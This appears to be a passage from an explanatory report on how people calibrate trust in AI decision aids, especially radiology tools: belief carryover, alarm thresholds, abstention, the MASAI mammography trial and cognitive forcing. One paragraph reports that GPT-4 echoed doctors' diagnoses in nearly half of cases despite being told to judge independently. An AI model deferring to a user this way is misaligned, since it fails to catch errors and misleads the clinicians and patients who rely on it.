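A single AI system can also be good at one job and bad at another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people judge the same system afresh when they give it a new job. In the study, 240 American adults used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten cases, and the order of the tasks varied. For each case, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then learned the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

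People carried some of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. For example, suppose one person finishes the picture task believing the AI is right 85% of the time, and another finishes the grammar task believing it is right 45% of the time. The first will start a travel planning task 12 to 17 points more optimistic than the second, even though both are about to see the same performance.

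The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not improve the prediction once the analysis included people's beliefs about that accuracy. This suggests that people carry their impression of an AI over to the next task even when it is wrong.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants knew that it was the same AI and did not know that its accuracy had been fixed separately for each task, so success on one was a reasonable, if weak, clue about the next. Some people are also more optimistic about automation in general. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation raised starting beliefs by about 8 points. The main analysis accounts for stable differences between people, but probably not perfectly, so the true carryover may be somewhat smaller than 3 points in 10.

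With self-confidence held constant, a 10-point increase in people's belief that the AI would get the next case right raised the odds that they let it answer by about 21%. With that belief held constant, 10 points more self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%. These beliefs therefore predicted reliance better than many of the trust questionnaires described earlier.

### Updating at half speed

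A mistaken starting belief would matter less if people corrected it quickly. To measure how quickly they did, Biswas and colleagues compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. They used the Beta-Binomial model, which represents a belief as a tally of imagined past successes and failures. After each new case, the belief should change by

(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

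where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, n₀ is the size of the original tally, and t is the number of cases seen so far, including the new one. A large tally makes a belief hard to shift.

Suppose the radiologist believes that a new tool is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it get 8 of 10 cases right. The tool then gets its first case wrong. Her belief should change by (0 − 0.8) / (10 + 1), or −7.3 percentage points, to 72.7%. This is the same as adding one failure to the tally, which gives 8 successes in 11.

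The participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as they should have under the model. At that rate, the radiologist's belief would fall by 3.8 points, to 76.2%. Because she is right on 76% of scans herself, she would still lean slightly toward following the tool, whereas after the full update she would prefer her own reading.

The gap grows with more evidence. If the tool is right on 10 of its first 20 cases, her tally should be 18 successes in 30, or 60%. If each of her updates is only 0.52 times as large as it should be, she would still believe that the tool is right about 70% of the time.

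At the start of each task, Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong, then used the replies to work out each person's tally. Someone who expects a single case to change her mind a lot has a small tally. In effect, people changed their beliefs about half as much as their own replies implied. Some of this shortfall may come from measurement error, because people answer such hypothetical questions imprecisely, which would make updating look slower than it was. But the estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 under several rules for discarding implausible answers.

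Slow updating may be consistent with the gauge experiments, even though a few failures there damaged trust in perfectly good aids. The figure of 0.52 combines reactions to successes and failures, so people could respond strongly to failures and weakly to successes and still produce a slope of about half. Earlier research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, found that people reacted more strongly to errors than Bayes' rule would justify.

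The two effects would add up for a radiologist who starts using a second tool. Her opinion of the first tool would influence her opinion of the second, which she would then correct too slowly. The participants learned the right answer within seconds, but feedback in a hospital is slow, so an opinion carried over from another tool could last much longer.

### One bad apple

Doubt can also spread between unrelated systems. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) tested this in an experiment with several prediction tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Richardson and colleagues propose that a failure weakens *human-AI collective efficacy*, which is roughly a person's belief that people and AI can do a job well together. If they are right, the failure damages the user's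 confidence in working with AI in general, and a particular tool's good record would not fully repair it.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) offer a different explanation. In 13 studies with 3,724 people, they described mistakes in public services, such as the allocation of benefits, made by either an AI or a person. Participants were more likely to generalise from one AI's mistake to other AI systems than from one person's mistake to other people. The researchers attribute this to social categorisation, with people seeing AI systems as members of a single, unfamiliar group. Moral judgements can spread in the same way. *The AI Double Standard* (Biswas et al., 2024) found that participants who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of all AI systems, and that this generalisation was stronger than for human agents.

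If people group AI systems because they know little about them, a specialist who knows her tools well should group them less, but nobody in these studies had worked with the systems for long.

### Why do the results conflict?

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the fighter pilots' result, but no one seems to have run novices and experts through the same task with the same aids, which would be needed to isolate its effect. Most of the experiments that found system-wide trust used students or people recruited online, who were new to the aids and used them for less than an hour. The pilots were experienced at flying, but they were also new to these particular drones. Lopez and colleagues also list an experiment by Foroughi and colleagues that found system-wide trust among military cadets, who may have had some familiarity with the equipment.

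Time spent with the tools may matter more than general expertise. Lopez and colleagues found only three studies of multiple aids that lasted more than one day, including the two by Lee and Moray. All three are among the few studies with evidence of component-specific trust. A person needs to see a fair number of cases from each tool before she can tell their track records apart. Until then, it is reasonable for her to judge each tool partly by how the others perform.

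The similarity of the tools also helps explain the pattern. Eight gauges with identical aids are easy to treat as one machine, while a pasteurisation plant's subsystems do different jobs. In *System Wide Trust* (2022), people rated a set of automated components and human crew members on how similar and how functionally related they were, and both ratings predicted how much trust changed after an error. The two ratings overlapped too much to tell which of them matters.

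However, making tools look different is not enough to make people trust them separately. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, and trust was still system-wide. The fighter pilots' drones came in two types with different names, and this made no difference either. Whether people trust tools separately may depend on whether they think of them as separate agents. That would fit the 1996 finding that distrust spread within a component but not beyond it, and the carryover between three very different tasks done by one AI. It does not fit the "one bad apple" result, in which people knew that the algorithms were separate.

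Feedback helps people hold a separate level of trust for each tool, but it has not been enough by itself. Walliser and colleagues, also cited by Lopez and colleagues, gave people feedback on every component's performance. People then trusted the components to different degrees, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the rest. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment had complete feedback on every case and still carried their beliefs over. The pilots had an advantage because someone told them about any error they had missed and which drone had made it.

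Lopez and colleagues suggest that workload is another cause, because a person who is short of time or busy with a second task may have no attention left to keep a separate record for each tool. This is plausible, but Rice and Geels found system-wide trust without a second task, and the fighter pilots avoided it in a demanding simulation.

Much of this research also treats any spread of distrust as a failure to separate the tools, but good decisions don't require complete separation. In the earlier example, the programs are right on 95% and 65% of scans, an average of 80%, and the radiologist is right on 76%. If her belief about each program is half its own record and half the average, she will credit them with 87.5% and 72.5%. Both figures are wrong, but she will still follow the better program and overrule the other, because only the first figure is above her own 76%. If the average makes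 up more than about 73% of her belief, she will credit the tumour program with more than 76% and wrongly follow it. She would have much less room for error with two tools whose accuracy was close to her own.

### Radiologists with several tools

None of these experiments used clinicians or medical AI. The closest medical evidence comes from Choudhury and colleagues, who found that clinicians' trust in one recommendation was linked to their trust in the next. But a single AI made all the recommendations, so the study can't show whether a false alarm from a tumour-detection program would make a radiologist ignore a correct alarm from a collapsed-lung program.

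A radiologist might be able to trust each tool separately because she has specialist training, like the fighter pilots, and uses the same tools for months. Her tools also look for different diseases, which should help her tell them apart. But she may see all their marks in the same viewer, perhaps in the same colour and under one company's name, which could make them seem like functions of a single system. She also gets little feedback, and it may not show which program was wrong. If a patient returns with a tumour that the software missed, she may remember only that "the AI" missed it.

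Nearly all of the experiments with several aids studied how a bad tool damages trust in good ones. In a hospital, it could be more dangerous for trust in a good tool to carry over to a bad one. Biswas and colleagues found that high beliefs carried over as well as low ones, so a radiologist who has used an excellent program for a year might trust a new, weaker one too much. She would then accept its wrong advice when she knows least about where it fails.

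## When should a tool speak up, and when should it stay silent?

A hospital can change how much its radiologists gain from a tool without retraining them or improving the tool. The hospital can adjust how readily the tool raises alarms, let it withhold advice, or use it to set how much human attention each scan gets.

### Setting the operating threshold

A diagnostic tool scores each scan and raises an alarm if the score passes the operating threshold. Scans with tumours tend to score higher than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap, so every threshold causes some errors. Schuler (2024) explains in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that *signal detection theory* sorts the outcomes of such decisions into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections (staying silent on a healthy scan).

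In this theory, how well a tool distinguishes the two groups is separate from how readily it raises an alarm. d′ ("d-prime") measures the first as the distance between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations. A tool with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. Moving the alarm threshold trades misses against false alarms without changing d′.

An alarm is worthwhile when the chance of a tumour, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the chance that the scan is healthy, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The tool should therefore raise an alarm when a score is at least β times as likely to come from a scan with a tumour as from a healthy one, where

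β = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold is

t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

standard deviations above the average healthy score.

The tool in the earlier example flagged 90% of tumours and 10% of healthy scans, and 1% of scans showed a tumour. Its d′ is 2.56, and its threshold is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital thinks a miss is 50 times as bad, β is 1.98 and the threshold should rise. Over 10,000 scans, the tool would then find about 84 of the 100 tumours instead of 90, and raise about 600 false alarms instead of 990. The extra misses would be as bad as about 275 false alarms, but the hospital would avoid about 390.

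The formula can't supply the cost ratio. Someone has to decide how many unnecessary follow-up tests are worth accepting to find one more tumour.

### Why equally accurate tools can deserve different trust

Suppose a tool flags 90% of the scans that show a disease (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent on 95% of those that don't (its *specificity*). A screening programme uses it on healthy volunteers, of whom 0.6% have the disease. A clinic uses it on patients with symptoms, of whom 20% do. The share of alarms that are right, called the *positive predictive value*, is

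(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| Per 1,000 scans | Screening programme | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Scans showing the disease | 6 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 5.4 | 180 |
| False alarms | 49.7 | 40 |
| Alarms that are right | 10% | 82% |
| Silences that are right | 99.94% | 97.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 94% |

The tool is about equally accurate in the clinic and in the screening programme, but an alarm is eight times as likely to be right in the clinic. A radiologist who based her trust on the tool's overall accuracy would believe far too many alarms in screening. She would have more reason to worry about missed cases in the clinic, where one in 39 scans without an alarm shows the disease, compared with about one in 1,600 in screening.

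### Responses to alarms and to silence

A radiologist therefore needs one level of trust for a tool's alarms and another for its silences. According to Schuler, Meyer proposed in the early 2000s that people respond to the two separately. Meyer called acting on an alarm *compliance* and holding back when the tool is silent *reliance*. This use of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one, which covers following advice in general.

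On this account, false alarms should mainly make users less likely to act on alarms, because a radiologist who has dismissed forty false marks has reason to doubt the next one. Misses should mainly make users less willing to rely on the tool when it stays silent. If the radiologist knows that the tool overlooks tumours, she has to search the unmarked scans thoroughly herself, which leaves less time for her other work.

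Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people adjust to how often a tool's alarms and silences are correct. When the share of correct alarms was 10 percentage points higher, people acted on about 7 percentage points more of the alarms without checking. The same increase in the share of correct silences led them to accept about 9 percentage points more of the silences without checking.

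It is less clear whether each kind of error damages only one response. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found largely separate effects among people who monitored gauges during simulated flights. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) then compared two aids that were both 60% reliable, one prone to misses and the other to false alarms. Misses affected only responses to silence, but false alarms affected responses to both silence and alarms. People using the aid prone to false alarms also did worse on a simultaneous tracking task than people with no aid.

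One likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts the work and turns out to be wrong as soon as someone checks it, while a miss may go unnoticed. False alarms could therefore lower a person's opinion of the whole aid. In the gauge experiments described earlier, they also damaged trust in other aids more than misses did.

That aid was an extreme case, however. Figures in *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) imply that it raised an alarm about nine times in ten, including 80% of the times when nothing was wrong. A smaller excess of false alarms can help. Schuler describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in which student pilots used an aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. They did better when it made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each.

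People also treat alarms differently if they can check them. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), people who couldn't check ignored many alarms when most were false (the *cry-wolf effect*). People who could look up more information ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. Making their other task harder led them to ignore alarms again. A radiologist can always check the image, so a high share of false alarms may do little harm on a quiet day but much more on a busy one.

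False alarms also contribute to alert fatigue in hospitals, since they give clinicians a good reason to pay less attention. But clinicians need effort to read even a correct alert and compare it with their own opinion, so the number of alerts may contribute too.

### Is there a reliability below which an aid does harm?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how unreliable an aid can be before it becomes worse than none. They collected 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid, and scored each from −2 to 2 according to whether the aid made a statistically significant difference. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

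An aid can do harm only if people keep using it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep relying on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their estimate was similar, at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks.

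Researchers such as Schuler still cite the 70% figure, but it is a poor guide to choosing a diagnostic tool. Reliability here means the share of all cases the tool gets right, including those where it rightly stays silent. In a screening programme where 0.6% of people have the disease, a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99.4% reliable but miss every case. The FAA researchers had the same problem with their own software for predicting conflicts between aircraft. It passed the 65% mark when they counted a large set of correct silences, but not when they counted none.

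The reliability at which a tool starts to help must also depend on how accurate the person is alone. Someone who settles disagreements with the tool by tossing a coin will gain from a 70% reliable tool if she is right 60% of the time alone, but lose if she is right 80% of the time. Rein and colleagues also looked for a minimum share of alarms that must be correct for people to benefit, but found no reliable link between the share of correct alarms and the benefit people got.

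### Withholding advice

A tool that can abstain can give bad advice less often without changing its threshold. The radiologist's tool in the earlier example is right on 90% of clear scans and 40% of scans where ribs overlap the suspicious spot. If it advised only on clear scans, its advice would be right 90% of the time instead of 80%.

Withholding advice may also affect how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports a preregistered experiment from October 2026 in which 455 people made eight financial decisions, answering first and then seeing an AI's response. The AI advised about half of them every time. It told the others that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two of the middle decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often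 people changed their answer to follow it.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The perceived experts were the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest. The difference between their response to abstention and everyone else's was statistically significant, but the small fall among everyone else could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

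Abstention seems to have kept the perceived experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted advice about equally often in both conditions before the first withheld answer (61% and 57%). Afterwards, they accepted it 67% of the time with the AI that sometimes abstained and 41% with the one that always advised. The decline looks like alert fatigue caused by the advice itself. False alarms can't explain it, because all the advice in the experiment was sound and nobody learned the right answers.

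The researchers attribute the effect to the mental burden of weighing each recommendation. Perceived experts rated this burden at 2.1 out of 5 with abstention and 2.6 without. However, in the statistical analysis it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the gain has some other explanation. One possible explanation is needless disagreement, because where one AI stayed silent, the other recommended a different option that was often no better than the person's own choice. The number of disagreements people had encountered did not predict how much advice they accepted later, but the group was too small to rule out a link.

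The participants were members of the public who felt confident about money, and a radiologist with real expertise might react differently. The AI also withheld its advice at random, whereas silence from a real tool would indicate that the case was difficult for the tool.

That creates a problem for tools that mark images. An unmarked scan normally means that the tool found nothing suspicious. If the tool also leaves scans unmarked when it is unsure, radiologists can't tell the two cases apart and may treat both as reassurance. The British breast-screening readers described earlier missed many more cancers when the AI hadn't marked them.

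A system presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026 states when it is unsure. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that it sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive results, reliable negative results, and cases where it tells radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Sensitivity averaged 95% with this system, compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading.

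Those figures come from an unusual set of mammograms. The *negative predictive value*, the share of "healthy" verdicts that are right, was 66.4% for unassisted reading, so about a third of the mammograms that readers cleared showed cancer. In ordinary screening, far fewer than one in a hundred would. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between assisted and unassisted reading, so readers may have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious without getting much better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said the system needs larger studies with more varied patients.

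### Passing cases to the person

When a tool abstains, the person still decides every case. In *learning to defer*, the tool decides some cases by itself and passes the rest on. The simplest rule is to pass on a scan when

chance that the radiologist is right > chance that the tool is right

for scans of that kind. A developer can go further and train the tool and the rule together, counting the radiologist's errors on every scan the tool passes on. The tool then gains nothing by improving on scans that she will read anyway, and can specialise in the others.

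In the earlier example, the rule would send her the 200 scans with overlapping ribs and leave the 800 clear ones to the tool. Together they would get 872 right, the same as if she had learned the tool's error boundary herself. If she had time for only 100 of the 200, the gain over the tool alone would fall from 72 correct scans to 36. The image experiment by Hemmer and colleagues described earlier used a similar rule.

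With deferral, the radiologist doesn't have to know where the tool fails, but someone still has to estimate how accurate she is on each kind of scan. That estimate may be wrong for a new colleague, or for the same radiologist at the end of a long shift. Deferral also leaves some patients with no human decision, which the law may not allow. *Triage* is a more cautious arrangement in which the tool sorts cases by risk. People can still make every decision, but they give more attention to some cases than others.

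### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, and it tested a form of triage. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. The trial changed this for half of the women, chosen at random (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). A commercial program called Transpara gave each of their examinations a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

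The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists viewed after first looking at the mammogram without the marks. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The table shows what happened among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

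| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Marks | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | no | 6 (1 in about 5,000) |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | yes | 30 (1 in 212) |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | yes | 208 (1 in 14) |

The score divides the women into groups with very different prevalence of cancer. If a radiologist's own reading had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, she would be right about 58% of the time when she suspected cancer in the highest group, and less than 1% of the time in the lowest. Lång and colleagues therefore wanted radiologists to recall women with high scores more readily and those with low scores less readily. They designed the trial "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", whereas most research treats an AI's influence on its users as a danger.

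*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found among all 105,915 women in the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

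| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not measurably increase. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights a drop in missed cancers, based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

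The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding the extra cancers early could be valuable if they would otherwise have appeared after the follow-up ended, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of *in situ* cancers, those that have not spread into surrounding tissue, which is mildly reassuring. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

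MASAI tested the triage, visible scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had no AI-only group, so it can't show complementarity. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a different approach. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. This protects the radiologists' first judgements from the AI's influence, but it doesn't save any readings.

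Other proposals would save radiologists more work. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations in which the AI would read first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. Human reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Because the study applied this rule to past examinations, it could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew the AI had selected every case they read.

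### Why the tool's best threshold may be wrong for the pair

The formula for β assumes that the tool's alarm is the final decision. When a radiologist decides, marking a tumour helps only if it makes her more likely to report it, and a false mark harms the patient only if she believes it. Suppose she reports a share *a* of marked tumours and *s* of unmarked ones, and wrongly reports a share *h* of marked healthy scans and *g* of unmarked ones. Leaving aside the time she spends checking, the best value for the pair is

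β(pair) = β × (h − g) / (a − s)

If she is good at dismissing false marks, h − g is small, so the tool should mark more readily than it would alone. It should mark less readily if its marks rarely change her mind about real tumours, because a − s is then small.

In the earlier example, there are 100 tumours in 10,000 scans, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the radiologist reports 95% of the tumours the tool marks and 70% of those it doesn't, and wrongly reports 10% of marked healthy scans and 4% of unmarked ones, β falls from 1.98 to 0.48. The tool's threshold should therefore be lower than the one that would be best if it worked alone.

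| Threshold | False marks | Tumours reported | Healthy scans reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the tool alone | 600 | 91 | 430 |
| Lower, and her responses stay the same | 1,590 | 94 | 490 |
| Lower, and she starts to discount the marks | 1,590 | 84 | 440 |

The lower threshold helps as long as she treats each mark as she did before. But it produces over 900 more false marks, and the experiments on false alarms suggest that these would change how she responds. The last row assumes that she now reports only 85% of marked tumours and 7% of marked healthy scans. She and the tool then do much worse together than they did with the tool's own best threshold. The figures are invented, but they show that a hospital can't calculate the right threshold from the tool's scores alone, or from her responses at a different threshold.

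People may get less from a good tool than such calculations assume. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid with a d′ of 3, better than the tool in this example, that also displayed a level of certainty. They performed about as well with it as the least efficient models for combining two judgements predict. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently than people did with the aid.

MASAI's designers showed marks on only about 30% of examinations, because more might have distracted the radiologists or led to more false alarms. Elsewhere, AI's effect on recalls has varied widely. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to where each programme set its triage threshold and how it settled disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.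 This explanation is plausible, although the programmes also differed in their patients, equipment and radiologists.

According to the same review, a programme chooses how much workload to save when it sets the threshold. Another hospital could therefore save more readings than MASAI did by sending fewer examinations to a second radiologist, but the trial did not test that setting. Even MASAI's cut-offs might not suit every hospital, because 14 of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and less experienced readers might respond differently to the same scores and marks.

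## How can advice be fitted to the person and the moment?

A hospital that can't change its tool's output can still choose when a radiologist sees it, what information comes with it, and what she has to do before accepting it. These choices can differ between radiologists, or even between scans. Most of them take extra time, and a step that makes her reject more wrong advice often makes her reject some correct advice too.

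### Who should judge first?

A radiologist can see an AI tool's marks as soon as she opens a scan, or record her own reading first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight gave provisional answers before seeing them.

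Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing the results. The table shows accuracy on the findings experts are least likely to dispute.

| | AI results shown immediately | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Immediate results raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right on more than two-thirds of findings. This AI was right on 94%, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with immediate results, at 91% compared with 90%. With an AI that was right only 60% of the time, immediate results would have lowered accuracy. The differences are too small and uncertain for two-thirds to serve as a rule,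 but in other settings too, the benefit of immediate results should depend on how often the AI is right.

Differences in how much people rely on advice may also explain why studies seem to conflict on whether people should make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Judging first looks best in experiments where people follow a lot of wrong advice, while the healthcare studies that Liu and colleagues pooled favoured reviewing the case and the AI's advice together. Making clinicians judge first could worsen the under-reliance found in most of the clinical experiments. The veterinary radiologists who answered first later changed only about one in twenty of the answers that differed from the AI's.

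Answering before seeing an AI's advice doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong advice. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to make meal-planning decisions for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right. Participants in the nephrology trial gave up a right answer after wrong advice only once, so knowing the subject may protect people more than answering first does.

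When the AI is a language model, the doctor's first answer can also influence it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who went first pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. Even so, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of cases. When the model went first, its answer matched all three diagnoses that doctors in the other group had given for the same case only 3% of the time. A model that repeats a doctor's ideas is less likely to catch her mistakes. Software could avoid this by getting the model's answer before sending it the doctor's, and hiding the model's answer until the doctor has given her own.

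Having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice may take longer, but the evidence is uncertain. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both arrangements. Doctors in the GPT-4 trial took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. A meta-analysis of software that finds lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, estimates that showing the software's marks after a first reading adds 78 seconds per CT scan, while showing them from the start saves 11. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but an extra 78 seconds per scan would add 52 minutes over 40 scans.

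Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice has some benefits that a comparison of accuracy may miss. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* discusses independent assessment as a way to keep doctors alert to a tool that suddenly fails after months of good performance. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a medical consultation were wary of diagnostic AI unless the doctor reached her own view before looking at its output.

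A hospital could also keep the tool's answer from influencing the radiologist. In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI answer independently, and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. Berger (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that, in all ten datasets tested, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. In the running example, the radiologist and the tool agree on 680 scans and are right on 620 of them. A second radiologist would have to be right on more than 180 of the other 320 (56%) for the arrangement to beat the tool alone. She may well manage that, but the hospital would have to pay for 320 extra readings.

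### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and makes the person think. Medicine and aviation used such steps, including checklists and deliberate pauses, long before modern AI. *To Trust or to Think* applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. In its experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. The AI's advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

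Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forcing steps worked about equally well, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
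| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that the steps offset this gain by making people less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% with the steps compared with 72% without them.

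The benefit also depended on *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of people high in this trait who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that chose an interface based on staff preference might get one that reduces over-reliance less.

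Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps were especially ineffective for people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking).

In their meal-planning experiment, Chen and colleagues also tested several additions to the AI's advice. Showing people how confident the AI was made them more accurate. Accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI asked questions that prompted reflection, or when people rated their own confidence. However, each version had only 18 participants, and they had already answered each question twice before the addition appeared, which was probably too late to prevent a hasty answer.

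### Adjusting to the user's trust

A forcing step on every case slows people who already doubt the tool as well as those who trust it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore tested an assistant that changed what it showed according to the user's trust. Members of the public chose between two answers to science questions, and doctors read patients' symptoms and chose among four diagnoses.

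Each person worked through 30 cases. For each one, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task.

In an initial experiment without any adjustment, people with more trust accepted more advice, both right and wrong. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. These trust ratings matched behaviour more closely than many of the questionnaires described earlier, perhaps because people rated their trust just before each new case.

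The researchers then counted trust ratings below 5 as low and above 8 as high, and tried four adjustments. The table compares each adjustment with an assistant that never changed, using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Trust | What the assistant did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Explained why its answer was right | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% |
| High | Gave reasons why its answer might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
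| Low | Displayed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before its answer | No clear benefit |
| High | Made the person wait 10 seconds before the final answer | Over-reliance fell |

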